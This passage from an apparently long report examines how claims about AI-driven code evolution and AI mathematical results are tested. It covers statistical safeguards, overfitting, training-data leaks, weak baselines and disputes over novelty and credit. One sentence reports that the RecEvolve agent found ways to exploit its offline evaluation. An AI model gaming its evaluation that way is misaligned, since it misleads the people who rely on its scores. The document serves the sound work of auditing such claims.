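where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from *M*. If the new agent wins 15 of 20, *p* is 0.021, which would pass the usual 5% threshold. But REUSE divides a single 5% allowance, say, among all the comparisons that could arise. If 50 comparisons shared it equally, each would get 0.1%, and the new agent would have to win 18 of the 20.

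The component that proposes new agents receives only REUSE's decision to accept or reject each one, not the agent's scores on these tasks, so it can't gradually fit its proposals to the test. The drawback is that REUSE will reject some real improvements. An agent that wins 15 of 20 disputed tasks is probably better, but that isn't enough evidence to accept it safely in a search that makes 50 comparisons.

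### Fitting the test instances

A program can do well on the kind of cases it was tested on and badly on others, even if every measurement is accurate. FunSearch's rules for bin packing are an example. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch's rules do this only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise tend to choose a bin with more space left. They beat best fit on the kinds of problem FunSearch's developers tested.

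Whether best fit works well depends on the sizes of the items. Suppose an item of size 5 could go into a bin with 7 units free or one with 9. Best fit chooses the fuller bin and leaves a gap of 2. If no item is smaller than 3, that gap will stay empty, and the other bin would have been a better choice. If items of size 1 and 2 are common, they will soon fill the gap.

In 2025 Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart compared bin-packing rules written by language models, including FunSearch's, with simple existing rules on a much broader range of problems. They found that most of the new rules didn't generalise well, while the simple ones did. The new rules may still be useful for packing items that resemble those in the original tests. These results don't contradict the narrower claim that FunSearch found better rules for particular kinds of bin packing, but they do contradict the claim that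 its rules are better for bin packing in general.

The remedy is to include different kinds of case when testing the final program, because new cases of the same kind can only show whether the search memorised details of the old ones. There was little sign of memorisation in Xu and colleagues' contest problems. Giving FlashEvolve 50 public cases instead of five raised its score on the hidden cases from 1,542 to only 1,557, far less than the variation between runs.

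### Answers in the training data

A language model's training data may include the test problems, or even their solutions. The model could then reproduce a good program that the search would be credited with finding. Using problems published after the training data ended prevents this. Gideoni and colleagues' experiments on mathematical bounds used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended in January 2025, four months before AlphaEvolve's results appeared.

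As a further precaution, Xu and colleagues finished designing FlashEvolve before using their ten post-cutoff contests. Developers can also fit a method to a benchmark, since months of adjusting a search on the same 40 problems may lead them to make choices that help only on those problems.

New problems stay new only until the next model is trained, and there are seldom many of them. Ten contests are too few to detect a small difference between methods. A cutoff also can't prevent other leaks. The COVID-19 forecasts, for example, used hospital figures that human teams didn't have at the time.

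### Weak baselines

A method can look good because little effort went into the alternative. Yang and Shi nearly drew a wrong conclusion for this reason when they compared a simple search, which revises the best prompt so far, with GEPA, a more elaborate system. One task was to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories, but the starting prompt didn't name them, so the search had to learn the names from its mistakes. GEPA's prompts sorted 66% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 37% for the simple search's prompts.

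The logs showed that GEPA's built-in instructions, unlike the simple search's, included a direction to copy useful facts from the feedback into the new prompt. Yang and Shi added one sentence with this direction to the simple search's instructions, and its score rose to 86%, using less than half as many tokens as GEPA. The original gap therefore came from the instructions rather than the search method. The 86% may be slightly too high, since they wrote the sentence after studying failures on the same task.

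*EvoRank* (2026), which used code evolution to rank search results, recommends building a strong baseline before starting the search. The procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the noise in the test by repeatedly drawing random samples of its queries, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score.
2. Build one good program by hand, using ideas from published work.
3. Start the search only if that program improves the score by at least 2.5 times the noise.

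If a known good idea barely affects the score, the test is too noisy to guide a search. In *EvoRank*'s experiments, for example, two other search algorithms, each with double the budget, gave results within the spread of the original three runs. The evolved programs also trailed the winners of a 2013 competition, so even a 13-year-old baseline can be hard to beat.

### Gains that depend on scale

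Searches often test small versions of a design because full-size ones cost too much. In July 2025 the developers of ASI-Arch, a system that designs language models, announced 106 new linear-attention designs that they said outperformed existing ones. Linear attention relates the words in a text using computation that grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square. The system had run 1,773 experiments, using about 20,000 hours of computing on graphics chips.

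The models in those experiments had at most a few hundred million parameters, while leading language models are many times larger. A design that helps a small model may make no difference to a large one, or even make it worse, so the experiments couldn't establish that any of the 106 would improve a leading model. The number of winning designs is also weak evidence by itself. If 1,773 designs were all exactly as good as the baseline, about half would score above it by chance. Stronger evidence would be gains that are large compared with the variation from training the same design twice.

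Small tests can also hide real improvements. *EvoRank* attributes much of its gap to the 2013 winners to features that are useful only with more data, such as how often people choose an item. An item that appears twice in a small sample has no reliable average, so a program that uses such averages scores poorly. *EvoRank* suggests screening programs on the small sample, then testing the survivors at full scale before choosing a winner. Screening would still discard a program that does badly on the small sample, so the threshold can't be too strict.

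### Twenty-seven recommendation and ranking systems

Recommendation and ranking software is a natural use for code evolution because companies can measure small gains across many users. Yang and Shi audited 27 such systems in 2026 and found no comparison with random search at an equal budget. None of the 27 reported how much results on a sealed test, meaning held-out cases that stay unused until the end, varied from one whole search to another.

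The audit shows that readers can't tell how much of the reported gains a random search using little compute would have achieved, or whether a second search would achieve them at all. It doesn't show that the gains are false. The comparison with random search matters particularly here because trying many settings of a recommendation model often improves it somewhat.

Two recent papers on recommendation systems include some of the right checks, but their measures of uncertainty cover different things. *Try Before You Evolve* (2026) gave each of five methods one hour on a graphics chip, including time spent on failed jobs and short trials. It used the test data only once, to evaluate the final models. The paper's method, RecRSI, beat one rival by 0.0050, or 8.7%, on a score that rewards placing the right item near the top of a list, with a 99.8% interval of 0.0003 to 0.0101. This interval comes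 from resampling the 9,716 test users, so it indicates how the two finished models would compare on other users like these. It does not indicate whether RecRSI would win again if both searches were rerun.

*DualEvolve* (2026) averages its main results over three random starting points for training the recommendation model. These capture variation from training but not from the search that designed the model. The paper checks variation from the search separately, by running each search method three times on three of its 16 combinations of dataset and model. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, which a confidence interval over users doesn't measure.

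### Stronger designs and their limits

Each of the following designs rules out some explanations for a gain and leaves others open.

| Design | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed test, opened once | the winner's score without selection bias | how it does on other kinds of case |
| Several whole runs, with intervals | how much the result depends on luck in the search | whether the test measures the right thing |
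| Predictions registered in advance | that nobody chose the hypothesis to fit the results | whether the baseline was strong |
| Forecasts scored on later events | that the program hadn't seen the answers | how it does when conditions change |
| Deployment trial | the effect on real users or machines | whether a simpler method would have done as well |
| Replication by outsiders | that others can get the result without the developers | anything about flaws in a test that both groups used |

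Registering predictions makes failures harder to hide. Yang and Shi registered 25 hypothesis tests before running the relevant experiments, and report that five predictions weren't supported. They had predicted, for example, that the sentence that fixed their simple search would do no serious harm on a second task, finding errors in translations, but it lowered accuracy from 65% to 59%. The starting prompt for that task already contained the possible answers, so copying more facts from the feedback added nothing useful. Without the registered prediction, they could have left this result out and reported only the 86% on bank questions.

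Forecasting future events is the surest protection against leaked answers, and Google's live disease forecasts are the best example so far in code evolution. But most problems don't produce new outcomes every week, and a single season may be unusual.

A deployment trial directly measures what a company cares about. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that redesigned part of a large recommendation system over more than 40 training runs. The new model scored about 20% higher on past data, and user satisfaction rose by 3.77% in live use. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that most of the gain disappeared. The live result matters more, especially because the agent had also found ways to exploit the offline evaluation.

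Live trials are slow, and a company can't expose its users to every candidate. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes a system for YouTube that therefore splits the work into two loops. One agent proposes models using quick tests on past data, and another looks for those that improve the live measures. Both share a journal of all earlier results, so the first agent can favour the kinds of change that have worked on real users. Live results are also affected by chance, so a company that tries 20 models on users and announces the best needs a further trial of the winner to measure its true gain.

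Replication is difficult because the people who know a system best are rarely independent of it. Gideoni did part of the work on simple baselines as an intern at Sakana AI, which makes ShinkaEvolve and employs Risi. Lange, ShinkaEvolve's lead developer, helped with the runs. These ties make it less likely that they used the system badly, and their conclusion was unfavourable to the company's own product. Xu and colleagues had no such connection but had to adapt ShinkaEvolve to their budget rules, so their changes could explain some of its poor performance. Both groups found that simpler methods did at least as well on contest problems, which is stronger evidence than either result alone because the most likely sources of error are different.

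## How is it established that a result is new, and whose it is?

A correct packing or proof may already have been published, and neither an evaluator nor Lean can detect that. Someone has to search the literature, which is difficult because mathematicians often state the same problem in different ways. Even when a result is new, the ideas behind it may come from people the announcement doesn't credit.

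### Was 49 really the record?

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Methods that assume *ab* = *ba* had already achieved this in 1968, the year before Strassen published his method, and needed only 46 multiplications by 1970. Popular accounts often said AlphaEvolve had broken a 56-year-old record, which can be true only of methods that never assume *ab* = *ba*.

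The 1968 method uses a trick by Shmuel Winograd. Each entry of the answer is made of sums such as *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂, where the *a*s come from a row of one matrix and the *b*s from a column of the other. For ordinary numbers,

(*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂.

One multiplication therefore gives both wanted products, plus two unwanted ones to subtract. The unwanted *a*₁*a*₂ is the same for the whole row and *b*₁*b*₂ is the same for the whole column, so a program has to calculate each only once. The 16 entries take two multiplications each, and the four rows and four columns also take two each, for a total of 32 + 16 = 48. In 1970 Waksman found a way to save two more multiplications, but it requires dividing by 2.

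The trick doesn't work on blocks, because multiplying out the left side gives *b*₂*a*₂ instead of *a*₂*b*₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices. Waksman's method therefore fails on blocks too.

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | What it requires | Works on blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's, applied twice | 49 | nothing special | yes |
| AlphaTensor's | 47 | arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 | yes |
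| AlphaEvolve's | 48 | complex numbers | yes |
| Dumas and colleagues' version | 48 | division by 2 | yes |
| Waksman's | 46 | *ab* = *ba* and division by 2 | no |

The original sources are more careful than the popular accounts, but some are more careful than others. When they announced the result, Novikov and colleagues wrote that Strassen's method had been the best known "in this setting", but the only condition they stated was that the matrices are complex. Dumas and colleagues put the important condition, "non-commutative", in their title. They also cite the earlier announcement, so AlphaEvolve may not have been first even in the narrower setting.

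### Old names and disguised results

A literature search has to cover every name for a problem. For example, the autocorrelation inequalities that AlphaEvolve worked on appear in other papers as "autoconvolution" inequalities, so a search for only one of those terms could miss a better bound.

A known result can also look new when written in different coordinates. Mathematicians have proved that every method for multiplying 2×2 matrices that uses seven multiplications is Strassen's in another form, so a search that found an unfamiliar method of this kind would have rediscovered Strassen's.

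For larger matrices, some tests can show that two methods are different. In a 4×4 method, each product's 16 weights for the first matrix form a 4×4 grid. The grid's rank is the number of independent rows, and it stays the same when someone changes coordinates. The same is true of the weights for the second matrix and for the answer. In AlphaEvolve's method, all three grids have rank 1 in 32 of the products and rank 2 in the other 16. A method with different counts can't be AlphaEvolve's method written in other coordinates, but matching counts don't prove that two methods are the same.

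Specialists can recognise connections that neither a keyword search nor a standard test would find, as Ferdinand Ihringer did with one of AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets. It makes sense to ask specialists before announcing a result.

Establishing that a result is new also requires a record of what is already known. The catalogue entry *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* credits each version of the 48-multiplication method separately and gives its year, so readers can see what each group added and check whether a claim was true when it was made.

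### Ten problems that were already solved

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive described a successful literature search as a mathematical breakthrough. The search concerned problems posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of them in scattered papers and talks. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains an online list that marks each one as open or solved.

According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Mehtaab Sawhney was looking for published solutions to problems on the list when ChatGPT pointed him to one. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more.

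eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes what happened next. Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. Weil later deleted the post.

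Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had copied answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. But ChatGPT had given Sawhney a reference, so at least in that case the false claim came from a person describing the results. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke correctly describe the ten solutions as previously published. They add that mathematicians had wasted effort on listed problems that turned out to be solved. The search was therefore useful, even though it didn't solve anything new.

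### Keeping track of what is new

Terence Tao maintains a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems. It separates new solutions from those with published precedents. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises its categories.

| Category | Entries | Relation to published work |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60 | nobody has found a comparable result |
| AI alongside literature | 25 | someone found a comparable result afterwards |
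| AI building on literature | 40 | people knew of a comparable result beforehand |
| Humans and AI together | 125 | varies |
| Literature search | 80 | the AI looked for earlier work |

In the first two categories, nobody knew of a comparable result when the AI produced its solution. In nearly 30% of these cases, people later found one. That share could rise, because there may be papers nobody has found yet.

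Researchers used a system based on Google's Gemini to study 700 listed problems. They counted 13 as addressed, but eight of those already had published solutions. *From Solvers to Research* reports five apparently new solutions, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports four.

These figures don't measure how often language models present published results as new. A model may remember a proof from its training data or work out an old result again without having seen it. No one seems to have directly measured how often each happens. The two cases can be hard to tell apart because, as François Charton of the company AxiomMath told Physics World, language models are good at finding earlier versions of a problem or proof.

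*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, which another AI system translated into Lean. Some of these problems turned out to have published solutions already.

Researchers have since built some of these checks into their tests. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems that Bloom chose from the 652 still open in August 2026. The curator may still have missed an old solution, which is the best-known danger, but the date makes later claims easier to judge. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, or about two problems.

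*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly chosen conjectures from research papers. If a model's proof mentions that later work settled the conjecture, the reviewer must say whether the proof relies on that work. The rule does not cover proofs that rely on later work without mentioning it.

Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős stated some of the problems ambiguously and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. A carelessly worded version may be easy to solve and of little interest, so a claim about an Erdős problem should include the problem's exact wording.

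### How someone else's idea can get into a system

A model's training data can contain an idea before anyone asks the model about it. A knowledge cutoff before a paper's publication doesn't always rule this out, because the model could have learned the idea from an earlier draft or a discussion of a talk. Developers may also continue to train a model after its stated cutoff.

Earlier work can also reach the system through prompts and tools, such as when a user pastes in a paper or an agent finds one online. Complete logs would show what the system received while working on the problem, but not what it had learned in training.

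A prompt can help even if it contains no method, as the hint about the size of Nikodym sets did. News that someone has solved a famous problem may help in a similar way, because others learn from it that the problem is worth more time and computing.

The most sensitive route is through other users' conversations. If a company trains on them, unpublished mathematics could influence a later model, even if the company removes the users' names. Only the company can search its training data for a particular draft, and even if it found one, it would be difficult to prove that the draft had affected a particular proof.

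### Buckmaster and OpenAI

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof involves several of these routes. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, in what Buckmaster calls a personal collaboration. They used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Late on 7 September 2026, they released their results, among them a proof that a fluid without viscosity can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next day.

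Buckmaster says he doesn't know how OpenAI so quickly reconstructed the details of their approach, according to Scientific American. He asked Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, whether the company's model had access to their Codex prompts, which they had believed were private. Bubeck said no. Buckmaster says Bubeck didn't answer when asked whether the model's training had involved user data. Buckmaster has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone of doing so.

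OpenAI says its effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says that its proofs differ significantly from theirs, and that its result for fluids without viscosity doesn't use an outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove the version with an outside force.

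The company's statements about training data are harder to interpret. It wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from "the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way. These statements can both be true if only older prompts could have had an influence. Buckmaster dates the main breakthrough to mid-August, within those two months, but he had started putting drafts into Codex before that period.

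OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. The prompts could reveal whether anyone had told the agents about the pair's approach, but not what the model had learned from earlier data. A single cutoff date couldn't establish that either, because the model was still in training during the run. An independent examination of the training records would be much stronger evidence.

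They also disagree about how OpenAI proposed to share the credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck suggested that he write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge as an author (Torres, 2026, *No. 025*). Bubeck denies trying to take away Alpöge's credit for his own work and has apologised for one remark (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*).

The credit due to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, is less disputed. According to Quanta Magazine, they developed the unusual strategy that both teams relied on. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster also credits them with the basic idea. So even a complete answer about the Codex prompts would settle only part of the question of credit.

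Torres reports a similar allegation about a different problem. The mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun reportedly believe that GPT-6 Astra's proof drew on their earlier ChatGPT conversations. This account of their belief is third-hand and doesn't establish that OpenAI trained on those conversations.

### Missing credit in the Yang–Mills proof

In another case, an expert committee found a problem with attribution. OpenAI had asked five physicists and mathematicians to assess its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited", but they don't name the researchers OpenAI should have credited.

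The committee also found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Its members wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The mathematical claim therefore still held, but the complaint about credit remained.

Critics objected when the committee held back OpenAI's material during its review. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, but it decided not to impose one until physicists have discussed the policy openly. On 25 November it released the rest of the material, marked as unassessed. Early release lets more specialists look for missing credit, but other people may already be repeating the original claim by the time they find any.

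### What a statement of credit should list

"Discovered by AI" is too vague to show who contributed what. A fair statement should cover at least six contributions, as in this example for the 48-multiplication method.

| Contribution | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | who turned the question into a search, and whose earlier work they used | researchers used the established description of a method as a set of weights |
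| Evaluator | who decided what counts as a valid answer and how to score it | Novikov and colleagues' test rounded the weights and checked the result |
| Hints | starting code, papers, targets and advice | a standard numerical optimiser and background information in the prompts |
| Search | the systems, their budget and the number of attempts | AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to the optimisation program |
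| Interpretation | who explained the result or made it more useful | Dumas and colleagues studied its symmetries and removed the complex numbers |
| Proof | who or what established that it is correct | an exact check of the equations, which anyone can repeat |

Dates make such a statement easier to check. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) is a good example. It says that the work began in April 2025, that the main ideas were in place by February 2026, and that they were presented at three named events that spring. It then lists the seven lemmas and propositions that were proved using GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can compare the dates of the public talks with the models' release dates, so they don't have to rely entirely on the paper's account.

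A detailed statement can also credit an AI system for a small part of a proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) cites a note by Alpöge on the Riemann hypothesis that credits Claude with one specific improvement. Under the American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines, the author has primary responsibility for the correctness of the work, so such credit doesn't make the system responsible for mistakes.
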